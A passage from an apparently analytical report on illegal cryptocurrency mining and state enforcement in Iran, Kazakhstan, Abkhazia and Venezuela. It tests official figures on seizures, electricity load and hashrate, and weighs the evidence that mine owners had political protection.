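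Miners seem to have replaced machines as fast as the authorities seized them. Smugglers bring machines in by boat and through unofficial crossings, according to bne IntelliNews. Hidden mining used roughly 1,200 MW in 2021 by the calculation above, and officials estimated that it used 1,400 to 2,000 MW in 2025. Both estimates are uncertain, but they give no sign that the seizures reduced the total.

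If confiscated machines are resold, the estimated removal rate is too high, because police could seize the same machine twice. Authorities in Alborz have destroyed some of the machines they confiscated. The national totals do not include what happened to the rest.

The rate is also an average over sites that face very different risks. The mines that officials find are mostly small. The 1,465 machines found in Tehran province came from 104 sites, an average of 14 each, and 26 mines in Alborz averaged between six and seven. If half of the 700,000 running machines were in places that no inspector enters, Iran would be seizing 23% of the other half each year. The published figures fit this just as well as they fit an equal risk for every site.

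Seizures appeared to be slowing by 2025. Tavanir's total was over 240,000 in February and over 250,000 in late July. If officials rounded both down to the nearest ten thousand, Iran seized at most 20,000 machines in those five and a half months, or about 44,000 a year, compared with 80,000. The July report names only six provinces, however, so the national total may have been higher. Police figures for 2026 are lower still, with Odoğlu (2026), in *İran polisi*, reporting 7,556 machines in four months, or about 23,000 a year. That would be 3% of 700,000 machines, but it leaves out any that power companies seized without the police.

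Seizing even a tenth of hidden machines a year is a weak deterrent. Suppose a used machine is worth $1,000 and its owner pays the maximum fine if caught. He would lose $4,000, so a one-in-ten chance of being caught costs him an average of $400 a year. A miner paying the median price in the Cambridge survey would spend about $1,300 a year on electricity for the same machine. A miner who steals power in Iran therefore saves more than he loses on average, unless he also expects to go to prison.

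Police can count the machines they seize, but calculating any of these rates also requires the number they did not seize, which nobody can work out from seizures alone. Inspecting a random sample of buildings would provide that number, and a sudden event that stopped every hidden machine at once might too.

### What happened when Iran cut its internet

Mining machines stop when they lose contact with their pool, so when the Iranian government cut off the internet in June 2025, it unintentionally repeated Dagestan's internet test on a whole country. Internet service became unreliable on 13 June, when the war with Israel began. According to the Internet Society, service stopped almost completely at 12:50 UTC on 18 June, partly returned early on 21 June and was back to normal on 25 June.

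National electricity use fell by 2,400 MW during the internet outage, and Tavanir attributed this to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. Allahdad told Energy Press that the figure came from load data for the days when the internet was down, so Tavanir inferred the number of machines from the fall in load. If each machine draws 2 to 3.5 kW, as Sefidmou says, the same fall could mean 690,000 to 1.2 million machines.

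The fall could also have had causes other than mining. It was only about 3.4% of Iran's record demand of 70,000 MW, and the country was under attack. Offices and factories that closed because of the bombing would have used less power, and so would businesses that could not work without the internet. The near-total internet cut lasted from Wednesday afternoon until early Saturday morning, Iranian time. Friday is the day of rest and many offices also close on Thursday, so load would have been lower than earlier in the week even in peacetime. Tavanir has not said publicly which days it compared, or whether it corrected for temperature.

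Licensed mines were disconnected too, so some of the 2,400 MW must have come from them. A month later, Allahdad still estimated that illegal mining was using nearly 2,000 MW.

The test would also have missed any mine that stayed online during the outage. A miner with a satellite link could have carried on, and Iranian police seized 997 Starlink terminals in the same four months of 2026 in which they seized the 7,556 machines. The government also doesn't cut everyone off equally. Iran International noted that accounts linked to officials stayed active during a later outage in the summer of 2025.

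Tavanir could probably settle much of this with data it already has. Mining machines lose contact with their pool within moments of an internet cut, while offices and factories close over hours or days. If load dropped by about 2,400 MW within minutes of 12:50 UTC on 18 June and rose by a similar amount as soon as service returned, mining would be by far the best explanation. A slow decline over several days would point to the war. Only the total has been published, and the war and the weekend were also reducing demand, so 2,400 MW is best treated as a rough upper limit on the mining that went offline.

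Some observers looked for confirmation in Bitcoin's world hashrate, which fell sharply that month. Allahdad said that various sites had put the fall at between 5% and 12%, and he thought 12% was too much for Iran to explain. Nobody observes the hashrate directly. As TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) explains, analysts infer it from how quickly miners add new batches of transactions:

hashrate = difficulty × 2<sup>32</sup> ÷ average seconds between batches

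Difficulty is a setting that Bitcoin changes about every two weeks to keep the average time between batches near ten minutes. Between changes, the estimate moves only when the time between batches does, and that time depends partly on luck. Miners would normally add about 370 batches in 62 hours, the length of the near-total cut. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 19, or 5%.

Variation of this size could easily hide Iran's contribution. At the average efficiency in the Cambridge survey, 2,400 MW would produce 85 exahashes per second (EH/s, or million trillion guesses a second), which is 9% of that month's peak of nearly 950 EH/s. Iranian miners probably use older machines, and if those need twice as much electricity per guess, the share is 4.5%.

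American miners also switched off that month. TheEnergyMag found that the seven-day average hashrate had fallen by 15%, with the steepest drop at Foundry USA, an American pool that has to comply with sanctions and is unlikely to serve many Iranians. JPMorgan analysts quoted in *Bitcoin Network Hashrate Declined in June as Miners Reacted to Recent Heatwave* measured a fall of only about 3% in the monthly average and attributed it to American miners shutting down in hot weather. Three companies in Texas operate more than 80 EH/s, about as much as the highest of these estimates for all of Iran.

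Iran cut its internet at least twice more in early 2026. *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) dates one shutdown to 8 January, during mass protests, and *Iran war* (Kasraie, 2026) dates another to 28 February, when the American and Israeli offensive began. Tavanir does not appear to have released a load figure for either. A figure for January would be especially useful, because that shutdown came before the year's attacks on power plants and outside the air-conditioning season. Comparisons from later in 2026 are nearly useless, because American attacks reduced the country's power output by nearly 7,000 MW, according to BBC News Persian's *How did US attacks on Iran’s infrastructure worsen the electricity crisis?* (2026). That is almost three times the drop in June 2025, and recorded load falls when a grid cannot meet demand, whether or not miners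 have switched off.

Independent estimates of Iran's hashrate conflict with all of the official ones. The data firm Hashrate Index put it at 9 EH/s at the start of 2026, and ForkLog reports that the country has since lost about 7 of those 9 EH/s amid the war. At average efficiency, 9 EH/s needs about 250 MW. Machines that use three times as much power per hash would need 760 MW, little more than half of Beklou's 1,400 MW. Either Iranian officials have greatly overestimated the mining in their country, or Hashrate Index has missed most of it. The firm could well be missing a lot, because American sanctions give Iranian miners good reason to hide their location from foreign pools. Nobody has reconciled the two sets of estimates, so the total amount of mining in Iran, and therefore the share that seizures remove, is poorly known.

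### Do state bodies mine?

Sanctions give the Iranian state a motive to mine. They have cut the country off from most international banking and made it hard to sell energy abroad. Mining uses gas and electricity to produce coins that can be sold abroad without a bank. In January 2022, Iran's central bank said it planned to use cryptocurrency for international payments, according to bne IntelliNews. But the government can also buy coins from private miners, so the motive alone does not establish who owns the machines.

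Critics have long accused the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with large business interests, of running or protecting mines. There is less public evidence for this than the accusation's popularity suggests. Machines did turn up in government offices, but an employee with a key could have put them there without anyone's approval. In June 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, accusing it of helping to process hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Guards, as The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) reported. That accusation is specific, but it concerns payments, and the coins could have come from anywhere.

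The argument that the Iranian state is involved in mining itself relies mostly on scale. An industry activist quoted by Iroon, an Iranian website, argued that neither ordinary people nor private companies could get enough electricity to run and cool 700,000 machines. But private miners could plausibly do so by spreading the machines across many small sites, because Iran has cheap electricity and many empty buildings. At 14 machines per site, the average for the mines found in Tehran province, 700,000 machines would need 50,000 sites, or about one for every 1,800 Iranians. Each site would use about as much power as a small workshop.

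The argument that hidden mines are protected is more persuasive for large ones. A site with several thousand machines draws around 10 MW and needs its own substation equipment, which the local power company would have to connect, so the company's staff would know about the site. If Iran has many unlicensed mines of that size and police rarely raid them, protection is the most likely reason. But the official totals do not break the machines down by site size or owner, so we can't use them to tell how much of Iran's hidden mining is protected.

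### Raids and a new law in 2026

Enforcement continued through the war. In June 2026, the deputy energy minister, Mostafa Mashhadi, again complained about illegal mining and promised that the government had plans to find and close the mines. Later that month, police in the oil-producing province of Khuzestan seized 489 machines from illegal workshops, according to The Monexus' *Iran seizes 489 illegal crypto miners in Khuzestan* (2026). By late August, the national police had counted 733 arrests and 721 court cases from four months of operations. Over those four months, they made nearly one arrest for every ten machines seized, while Malaysian police made about one for every 120. Iranian police are therefore much more likely to catch a person along with the machines, although the figures do not show how many of those arrested were convicted.

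On 2 December 2026, Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill aimed at miners who use electricity, gas or other fuel without authorisation. They would have to pay two to four times the cost of what they used and lose their equipment to the state, and repeat offenders could go to prison, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). The bill's coverage of gas and other fuels matters because a miner with his own generator does not appear in the grid's data.

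Osman Salari, a member of parliament's legal committee, told reporters that mining equipment uses as much electricity in an hour as 440 homes in Tehran. Officials had used the same number in 2025 for the electricity needed to mine one bitcoin. By Sefidmou's figures, one machine uses the same amount of electricity as 12 homes, so about 37 machines would match 440 homes.

How much the bill would deter miners depends on which electricity price the courts use. The penalty is a multiple of the cost of the power, and Iranian consumers pay about a tenth of what it costs to produce. If courts use the consumer price, the maximum penalty of four times that cost would be about 40% of what the power cost to produce.

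## What happens when mine owners have political protection?

In February 2022, officials in Kazakhstan cut off 202 megawatts (MW) of illegal mining in three days, about a seventh of the unregistered mining that members of parliament thought the country had. At the pace of Iran's seizures, cutting off that much would have taken well over a year. The speed suggests that somebody already knew where many of the mines were. The authorities then linked mines to several members of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev's circle, which had just lost much of its power.

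### From surplus to shortage

Kazakhstan had more electricity than it needed after its Soviet-era industry shrank, and large-scale miners began to arrive in 2017. Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) reports that about 100 mining-related companies registered with Astana Hub, a technology park whose members could import equipment duty-free. More machines came over the border after China banned mining in 2021, and Kazakhstan became the world's second-largest mining country, with nearly 20% of the global hashrate.

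Kazakhstan's electricity use grew by 8% between January and October 2021, four times the usual rate. It grew by 11.6% in the south, which depends on a few overloaded lines from the coal plants of the north, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023), which draws on three months of fieldwork. Three large northern power plants went into emergency shutdown that October, and the state grid operator, KEGOC, began to limit miners' power.

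Three members of parliament wrote to Kazakhstan's government on 26 January 2022 that about 70 registered mining companies used 700 MW and that unregistered miners used more than 1,400 MW. Other estimates were lower. Pulitzer Center's *With 'fully legal' cryptocurrencies, the country hopes to compete* gives a total of just over 1,500 MW, two-thirds of it unregistered. None of these figures came with a method. The members of parliament's figures add up to more than 2,100 MW, although peak demand had grown by only 1,500 MW in a year. Both numbers could be right, since some of the mines were older, but officials also had a reason to blame miners for the shortage. In *It's a mess* (Bisenov and Tobin, 2022), market analysts blamed the blackouts on worn-out infrastructure instead. The country's power system had 4,458 breakdowns in 2020, before most of the miners arrived.

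Kazakh officials call all unregistered mining "grey", including mines they know nothing about. It is harder to establish how much of it was grey in the narrower sense that officials knew about it and left it alone.

### Registered miners lost power first

The government's first restrictions hit miners who had given it their addresses. By December 2021, a partner in an Almaty investment firm saw "zero potential" for Bitcoin mining in the country, according to The National's *Bitcoin mining boom fizzles out in Kazakhstan* (2021). On 24 January 2022, KEGOC disconnected the registered miners. A day later, a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan for about twelve hours. The three members of parliament complained that KEGOC could switch off registered miners in a shortage but had no control over illegal ones, who kept overloading the grid.

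Registering could even get a miner shut down. A woman who ran several small mines in the south told Estecahandy that she took the steps needed to pay the mining tariff in 2021. Staff from the electricity company soon arrived with police officers and told her to stop. When she asked why, one of the officers laughed and said they had found her because she had declared her mines. She knew of undeclared mines that kept running. This is one person's account, but it fits the larger pattern. Iran's summer bans also put miners with known addresses at a disadvantage.

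Nazarbayev had resigned in 2019 after nearly thirty years as president, but he and his associates stayed close to power. In the same weeks, in January 2022, a protest over fuel prices grew into mass unrest about corruption and living standards, and more than 200 people died. The unrest greatly weakened Nazarbayev's remaining influence, according to BTI Project, and his successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, replaced him as chairman of the Security Council.

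### The inspections and the names

In early February, Tokayev ordered officials to identify every mine in the country. Mobile groups from the energy ministry and law enforcement went out from 18 to 20 February. *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*, from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, lists 34 sites in four regions with a combined 202 MW. An energy ministry release cited by Estecahandy gives the same total for only 13 mines. The average site drew about 6 MW by the first count and nearly 16 MW by the second. Even 6 MW means about 1,800 machines per site, compared with an average of 14 at the mines Iranian officials found in Tehran province.

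On 15 March, the Financial Monitoring Agency, which investigates economic crime, announced that 106 mines had closed. Of these, 55 closed voluntarily and 51 were forced to, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022). The agency suspected those 51 of various offences, according to The Block's *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners* (2022): failing to report that they had started mining, connecting to the grid illegally, setting up in special economic zones, and evading taxes or customs duties.

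The agency also named people connected to the mines. ForkLog's *Over 100 Bitcoin-mining firms shut down in Kazakhstan* quotes the agency's statement that the firms that closed voluntarily included some in the Pavlodar region affiliated with Bolat Nazarbayev, the former president's brother, and Alexander Klebanov, who chairs a power company that supplies more than two million people. Others were affiliated with Kairat Sharipbayev, a former chairman of the state gas company QazaqGaz, in the Aktobe region, and with the businessman Yerlan Nigmatulin in Karaganda. DigitalMoneyBox's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Over 100 Crypto Mining Farms* reports that the mines the agency considered illegal included firms linked to Kairat Itegmenov, one of the country's richest people, and Tlegen Matkenov, a former department head at the interior ministry.

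The official allegation against the four men linked to voluntary closures is narrow. The agency published their names under a headline about illegal mining, but bne IntelliNews points out that it did not directly accuse Bolat Nazarbayev of mining illegally. Estecahandy reports that prosecutors did not pursue any of the four for illegal mining.

### How much power did the closures save?

The March figures are inconsistent. The agency said it had seized 67,000 machines, worth about $193 million. At 3.3 kW each, they would draw 221 MW. Estecahandy reports that the closures cut the country's daily electricity use by 600 megawatt-hours (MWh). That is an average load of only 25 MW, enough for about 7,600 machines.

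| Reading of the figures | Average load | Share of 1,400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MWh a day | 25 MW | 2% |
| 67,000 machines at 3.3 kW | 221 MW | 16% |
| 600 MW, if the unit is wrong | 600 MW | 43% |

The agency probably meant 600 MW. DigitalMoneyBox gives the saving as 600 MWh without a period, so "daily" may be a later interpretation. If the 106 mines were as large as the 34 that inspectors stopped in February, they would have drawn about 630 MW. The seized machines could account for a third of that, but the owners who closed voluntarily took their equipment away. The agency later confused MW and MWh in a case from East Kazakhstan.

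Some of the machines may also have been idle already, in which case seizing them saved no power. Or the 67,000 "units" may include graphics cards, which use about a tenth as much power as a mining machine, though the agency's valuation of about $2,900 a unit is more typical of mining machines. Nothing published confirms the 600 MW reading, so the crackdown could have cut unregistered mining by anything from a negligible amount to nearly half.

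### Untouchable, or just not a priority?

One explanation of these events is that officials knew about the large mines but could not act against them until their owners lost political power. The rival explanation is that nobody objected much to the mines while electricity was plentiful, and that the shortage forced the government to act against all of them.

The electricity shortage clearly came before the unrest. Miners were already losing power in October 2021, three months earlier, and the later measures affected companies with and without political connections. Astana Hub expelled its mining companies, and the grid operator put miners last in the queue for electricity. Large-scale unregistered mining was also fairly new. Many of the mines had probably been running for a year or less, and finding one can take months.

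But a shortage alone doesn't explain why the government cut off a third of the mining load and left the rest connected. Either officials did not know where the unregistered mines were, or they knew and held back. For small mines, ignorance is a good explanation. Mahsat Quandykov, who led the search in Almaty, told Bisenov and Tobin that his officers found a 150 kW mine in a greenhouse "only because we were tipped off".

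The authorities probably knew about the large mines, since the local power company has to connect any site of several megawatts. Inspectors reached at least 13 such sites within two weeks of the president's order. The owners of another 55 mines shut them down voluntarily, which makes more sense if the authorities already knew whom to call.

Local power company employees may know about a mine when officials in the capital do not, though, and owners without political rank can bribe those employees to keep quiet. Near the southern city of Taraz, investigators found a mine in a former textile factory that paid a preferential electricity rate, supposedly for making clothes. Its backers, described only as foreign investors, had allegedly bribed employees of the regional grid and the electricity supplier with up to 1.5 million tenge ($3,000), about what the Financial Monitoring Agency thought one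 mining machine was worth.

Criminals also sold protection. In the summer of 2022, police arrested 23 people near Almaty on suspicion of forcing IT specialists to run illegal mines and of extorting and protecting other illegal miners. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* (2022) puts the gang's profit at $300,000 to $500,000 a month.

The list of names is weaker evidence for the first explanation than it seems. Estecahandy notes that the prominent figures on it were all close to Nazarbayev, and treats the crackdown as part of Tokayev's effort to dismantle that network. But after thirty years of Nazarbayev's rule, most people rich enough to own a large mine would have had some tie to him. The government also had a motive to publish these names in particular, and did so two days after the arrest of Nazarbayev's nephew, Kairat Satybaldy. If people still in favour owned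 mines, the government would probably have left them off the list, so the list can't show whether protection ended or only passed to other owners.

The two explanations are stronger together than either is alone. The shortage gave the government a reason to cut mining, and the unrest made it much less risky to act against the mines of Nazarbayev's associates. Evidence that somebody blocked an inspection before 2022 would directly prove that these mines had been protected, but the published accounts do not contain any.

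A mine's long survival doesn't prove that it had a protector. In 2022, three Astana residents set up a mine disguised as an engine-processing centre, and it ran for two years. Pak reports in *Three Astana Residents Fined for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation* that it used as much electricity as a residential district. The 1,257 machines that investigators seized would draw about 4 MW if they all ran at once. The court fined the three and ordered them to give up 143 million tenge in proceeds, and neither the charges nor the verdict mentions a protector. Tengrinews' *Mining farm was uncovered in Astana* reports that the miners also owed 25 million tenge for electricity, so their supplier had a financial reason to investigate the site.

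### When the electricity supplier is involved

A supplier has no such reason if it profits from the mine. In 2025, the Financial Monitoring Agency and the National Security Committee, Kazakhstan's intelligence service, accused power companies in the East Kazakhstan region of secretly selling miners electricity meant for households and social facilities. The sales allegedly went on for two years and earned 9 billion tenge (roughly $17 million) in illegal profit. Narikbaeva reports in *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* that investigators had identified one suspect, who allegedly spent the money on two flats and four cars. The investigation was still open.

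The agency gave the amount as more than 50 MWh and compared it to a year's use by a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people. That would be at most 1 kWh per person for the year, so the agency must have meant 50 MW. A 50 MW load would use 876 million kWh over two years, which puts the alleged profit at about 10 tenge, or 2 US cents, per kWh. That margin is believable, since the public was paying 15 to 25 tenge per kWh in 2022. A 50 MW load would run about 15,000 mining machines, more than most of the sites inspected in 2022 could have held.

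Kazakh investigators get many of their leads from power companies. In Almaty, Quandykov's officers go out when a regional supplier reports a surge in demand. A supplier that sells power to the mine can protect it by not reporting the surge.

A complicit supplier can also hide mines from the energy balance. Suppose it takes 150 MW from the national grid, delivers 100 MW to homes and 50 MW to mines, and records all of it as household use. The balance then shows no unusual losses. Tamper alarms do not help, because nobody has tampered with a meter. A list of the largest customers does not help either, because the supplier compiles it and can leave the mines out.

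An investigator would need records that the supplier does not control. A meter on the line into the supplier's network, read by the national grid operator, would record the full 150 MW at all hours. Households use much less electricity at night than in the evening, so demand that stays 50 MW too high until morning would be suspicious. A 50% rise in the average home's recorded use would also be suspicious, but calculating that average would require an independent count of the homes. Neither check is difficult, but both require an outside body that has the data and wants to investigate.

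Some mines are hidden even from honest electricity suppliers. Estecahandy describes two greenhouse businesses that resold their surplus electricity to undeclared miners, who therefore never appeared as the supplier's customers. Other miners bought from power plants. The members of parliament complained about an 8 MW mine that paid 11 tenge per kWh at the Shardara hydroelectric plant, in a region short of electricity. A mine inside a power plant can take electricity before it reaches any feeder, so an energy balance further down the line won't include that electricity.

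Comparing a factory's electricity use with its output might expose a mine behind the factory's meter, but only if the investigator knows the industry well. The activist Arman Shuraev said that a ferroalloy plant in the Karaganda region was hiding a mine and used at least three times as much electricity as it should. Bisenov and Tobin estimated that it used more than ten times as much as similar plants. Local media gave its output as 57,000 tonnes a year and its power capacity as 64 MW, which is 9.8 MWh per tonne at full load. That would support Shuraev's figure if the plant made ferrochrome, which takes 3 to 4 MWh per tonne, but making ferrosilicon takes 8 to 9 MWh per tonne and would account for most of the electricity. A lawyer for the company denied that there had been a mine, while a worker at the site told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that there had been one and that the equipment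 had since been removed.

### What the new rules changed

The government first withdrew the benefits it had given miners. Astana Hub's former members had to pay the duties they had avoided. In May 2022, the first deputy prime minister, Roman Sklyar, told parliament that the government was checking whether officials had improperly let mining companies into the park.

Kazakhstan's law on digital assets took effect in April 2023. It requires separate licences for the operators of mining sites and the owners of machines, and it keeps mines away from residential areas. It also limits where miners can get electricity. Daniyar Mubarakov, head of the industry's association, listed the permitted sources in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is shifting from restricting cryptocurrency mining to its developing*. Miners can bid at auction for the national grid's surplus, which is mostly available at night,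 or import power. They can also generate their own off the grid, or buy from renewable plants that have no investment agreement with the state.

These limits can change a legal mine's metered load. In late 2022, the country's largest mine was already running on imported Russian power from midnight to 8 a.m. and at weekends. That is 88 of the 168 hours in a week, or a load factor of about 0.5. Where legal mines keep such hours, a load that never drops is a better sign of illegal mining.

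The law also requires licensed miners to work through accredited mining pools, which report to the state how many coins each miner receives, a record that power companies do not keep. An inspector can compare a miner's coins with its electricity use, since a machine of known efficiency needs a predictable amount of power. Licensed miners must also sell 75% of their coins through exchanges in Astana's financial centre. The law bars them from running AI servers or other computers in the buildings where they mine, a rule that Mubarakov's association wants to abolish.

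None of this applies to a miner who stays outside the system, and legal mining shrank. Mubarakov counted 195 registered miners in 2022 and 55 in 2024. The number had risen to 78 by 2026, according to Valiyeva in *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*, but output had not recovered. Licensed miners produced 2,300 bitcoins in 2025, 1.4% of the roughly 164,000 issued worldwide. With machines of average efficiency, that takes between 220 and 300 MW, less than half of what registered miners used in 2021. The mines in the East Kazakhstan case would have used about a fifth as much power as the whole licensed industry. Most of those two years of sales came after the new law took effect, so the rules made the sales illegal but did not expose them quickly.

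Some of the unregistered miners may have moved. Officially, all the mines found in 2022 have closed, but the Pulitzer Center's reporter heard persistent rumours that some had reopened elsewhere in Kazakhstan under a new disguise. No public estimate of unregistered mining since then is detailed enough to test these rumours.

In August 2026, the government began to offer large miners a better deal. The rules it approved in July set aside 300 MW from one coal plant, Ekibastuz GRES-1, for companies that own a mining centre of at least 150 MW. These companies can buy electricity directly from the plant for ten years at or below its regulated price. In return, they give the state 10% of the coins left after they pay for electricity. Orda.kz's *Electricity in Exchange for Crypto* explains that the fund receiving the coins can check companies' reports against pool data and the public record of transactions.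 A miner who wants a larger allocation must install meters and automatic cut-off equipment compatible with the grid operator's systems.

This arrangement reduces dependence on the supplier's word, because the pool, the grid operator and an independent auditor each hold part of the record. But 300 MW is enough for only two sites of the minimum size at full power. Estecahandy warned in 2023 that only the largest companies, those able to negotiate with the authorities, were likely to survive. The state now earns less whenever a site switches off, so officials would reduce the state's income if they disconnected one of the new partners for breaking the rules.

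## Why do governments tolerate mining that strains their own grids?

Abkhazia and Venezuela both legalised cryptocurrency mining when they were already short of electricity, and both later banned it, but miners have kept working in both places. One reason is that a miner keeps all his coins while everyone on the grid shares the cost of the power, so he loses more from a ban than any one neighbour gains. In Abkhazia, Russia, not the local government, paid for years of imported electricity to cover the shortage. Venezuela stopped its miners during a corruption purge, and officials only later gave the state of the grid as the reason.

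### Abkhazia's on-and-off bans

Abkhazia, a strip of the Black Sea coast with about 245,000 people, broke away from Georgia in a war in the early 1990s. Russia is the only major country that recognises its independence, and most others consider it part of Georgia. Abkhazia and Georgia still jointly run the Enguri hydroelectric plant, Abkhazia's main source of electricity. Every winter the plant's output falls because the river is low, while demand rises as people turn on their electric heaters. Abkhazia makes up the difference with power from Russia.

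Electricity in Abkhazia costs almost nothing. The tariffs date from 2011, and most residents don't even pay them because the power company, Chernomorenergo, has no effective way to collect, according to IWPR's *Cryptocurrency Threatens Abkhazia's Energy Access*, a report from early 2021. In January 2023, the company collected a record low of 10 million roubles (about $132,000) from the population, according to JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia*. At the 3.90 roubles per kWh that Russia later asked, that sum would have bought less than six hours of the electricity Abkhazia was using.

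The Malaysian power company's methods would not work well here, because most of a miner's neighbours don't pay for electricity either. An energy balance would be little help, as in the Dagestan villages. The economy minister, Cristina Ozgan, told IWPR that the metering system was out of date.

The law on mining has changed several times. At first, companies could mine with a permit. In early 2021, while the Enguri plant was shut for repairs, the government banned all mining. Many people who had bought machines legally kept using them. One miner told JAMnews that he bought his in 2021, when mining was legal, and kept mining after the ban because the machine used no more power than an oil heater. He did not think of himself as a criminal, and he spent the proceeds on a family holiday.

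In early 2025, Abkhazia's ban still left anyone with a separate supply from a small hydroelectric plant free to mine. According to JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*, penalties applied only to miners who connected illegally to Chernomorenergo's grid, and a bill to prohibit mining completely had passed only its first reading.

Abkhazia's legislators were debating a mining ban on 18 December 2024 when one of them, a fierce opponent of mining, shot dead a colleague, Vakhtang Golandzia, and wounded another, Kan Kvarchia. Eyewitnesses cited by JAMnews said the men were arguing over whether to ban mining completely or allow it at small hydroelectric plants. Benson (2024), writing the day after the killing in *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side*, considered the motive unclear. Abkhazia was in turmoil for other reasons too. In November, protesters had stormed the parliament over a deal for Russian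 investors, and the president had resigned. Moscow had then suspended almost all its funding, and low water had shut down the hydroelectric plant.

Abkhazia has since banned the import and use of mining machines until the end of 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia*, but officials continue to find them. In September 2026, police took 45 running machines from the grounds of a private house, according to the state news agency Apsnypress (*45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в селе Пакуашь*, 2026). A few days later, customs officers seized another 19 in the same district, only ten of which were running (Apsnypress, *19 аппаратов для добычи криптовалюты изъяли в Очамчыре*, 2026). At the end of November, Caucasian Knot reported that three working machines had been found in a flat.

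### How much of Abkhazia's shortage is mining?

In late 2024, the head of Chernomorenergo said that mining was using 350 million kWh, more than half of the electricity shortage. Inal Khashig, who edits JAMnews in Abkhazia, repeated the figure in an opinion piece and added that mining used as much electricity each day as the whole territory consumes in nine hours. He did not say what period the 350 million kWh covered, and the amount of mining it implies depends heavily on that. The table compares the load implied by three possible periods with Abkhazia's average load of about 460 MW in January 2023.

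| Period for 350 million kWh | Average load | Machines at 3.3 kW | Share of January load |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 40 MW | 12,000 | 9% |
| November to March | 97 MW | 29,000 | 21% |
| 85 days | 172 MW | 52,000 | 38% |

Khashig's nine hours a day would be right only for the 85-day period, which would put the mining load at 172 MW, or one mining machine for every five residents. Mining would also have grown by more than Abkhazia's total electricity use had. Annual consumption rose from 2 to 3 billion kWh between 2019 and about the end of 2023, according to JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia; owner said to be "influential person"*, which misprints the unit as megawatts. That increase is an average load of only 114 MW. A full year is therefore the most plausible period, and 40 MW the best estimate of the mining load.

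At 40 MW, mining explains about a third of the growth in electricity use since 2019. JAMnews also stated that illegal mining had raised electricity use by 50%, which would mean miners caused all of the growth. Electric heating that nobody pays for is a likely explanation for much of the other two thirds.

Mikhail Logua, who then ran Chernomorenergo, had a better argument for blaming miners. He told IWPR that consumption stayed as high as the year before even when the pandemic had closed everything else. But people stuck at home also use more electricity, especially when it is almost free. Caucasian Knot noted that the company's data were not enough to determine whether mining had caused the crisis.

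The claim that mining causes half the shortage is probably an overestimate too. If 350 million kWh is more than half, the whole shortage is under 700 million kWh. Nearly all of it falls in winter, but miners work all year. Between November and March, a steady 40 MW uses about 145 million kWh, or a little over a fifth of a 700 million kWh shortage. The share reaches half only if summer mining is counted towards a winter shortage.

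Even a fifth is a lot for an activity that employs few people. But energy experts cited by JAMnews warned that Abkhazia would still lack a stable winter electricity supply if mining stopped altogether.

### Why small miners ignore the bans

A man whom JAMnews calls Beslan bought a mining machine for 150,000 roubles ($1,500) in the summer of 2024, when the power supply seemed reliable, and put it on his balcony in Sukhumi, the capital. He expected it to pay for itself in six months, which means earning 25,000 roubles a month. It drew 3.5 kW, or about 2,560 kWh a month, which would cost 10,000 roubles at the Russian price. A realistic tariff like that might have slowed him down without stopping him, because by his own forecast he would still have made a profit and recovered his money in ten months.

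When the outages began that autumn, the authorities asked miners to switch off. Beslan left his machine running and turned off one of his heaters instead, reasoning that it would make no difference to the grid. He was right about a single flat, since his machine used about one part in 130,000 of Abkhazia's winter load. Switching it off would have cost him his income without making his own lights any more reliable. But when the owners of 12,000 machines reason the same way, they add 40 MW to the load.

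The police confiscated Beslan's machine and reported him for an administrative offence. Criminal liability started only at about 300 kW, enough for some 90 machines. (JAMnews gives the limit in kilowatt-hours, which must be a mistake.) The interior minister, Robert Kiut, complained that whenever police found a farm of that size, it turned out to have several owners who had split the power between them. In February 2023, police found 171 machines in a Sukhumi car repair shop. At 3.3 kW each, they would have drawn about 560 kW, so dividing them evenly between two owners on paper would have put each owner below the 300 kW limit that came later.

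Kiut wanted to make the owner or tenant of the property criminally liable instead. The head of customs, Otar Khetsia, doubted that any law would work unless officials were determined to enforce it. "We don't catch or prosecute murderers, so what can be said about miners?" he asked. He preferred to destroy the machines, but that required a court order, and the warehouse for confiscated equipment was already full.

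Abkhazia can nevertheless find small miners quickly when it tries. Its security forces seized more than 1,000 machines in three weeks of February 2023. If there were about 12,000 machines, that was 8% of them, close to the share Iran seizes in a year. But the campaign began because the power was running out, and the pressure to continue weakens once the river rises. Beslan bought his machine during one of these quieter periods. Miners who do the same can replace much of the seized equipment before the next winter.

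### Venezuela promotes mining, then stops it

Venezuela has some of the cheapest electricity in the world, and hyperinflation made its currency nearly worthless. Mining gave families an income that kept its value. *Crypto in Venezuela* (López and Doucette, 2024), published by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, reports that one miner said in 2017 that a single rig could feed a family. López is a leader of the Venezuelan opposition, and the paper is very critical of the government, but Bloomberg's reporting supports its basic account of how the state promoted cryptocurrency and then turned against it.

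Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, promoted cryptocurrency as a way around American sanctions. In 2018 his government launched the petro, a digital currency that it said was backed by oil. He also created a regulator, Sunacrip, to manage the petro and supervise other cryptocurrency businesses. The government legalized licensed mining in September 2020, eighteen months after a blackout that left the country without power for nearly a week.

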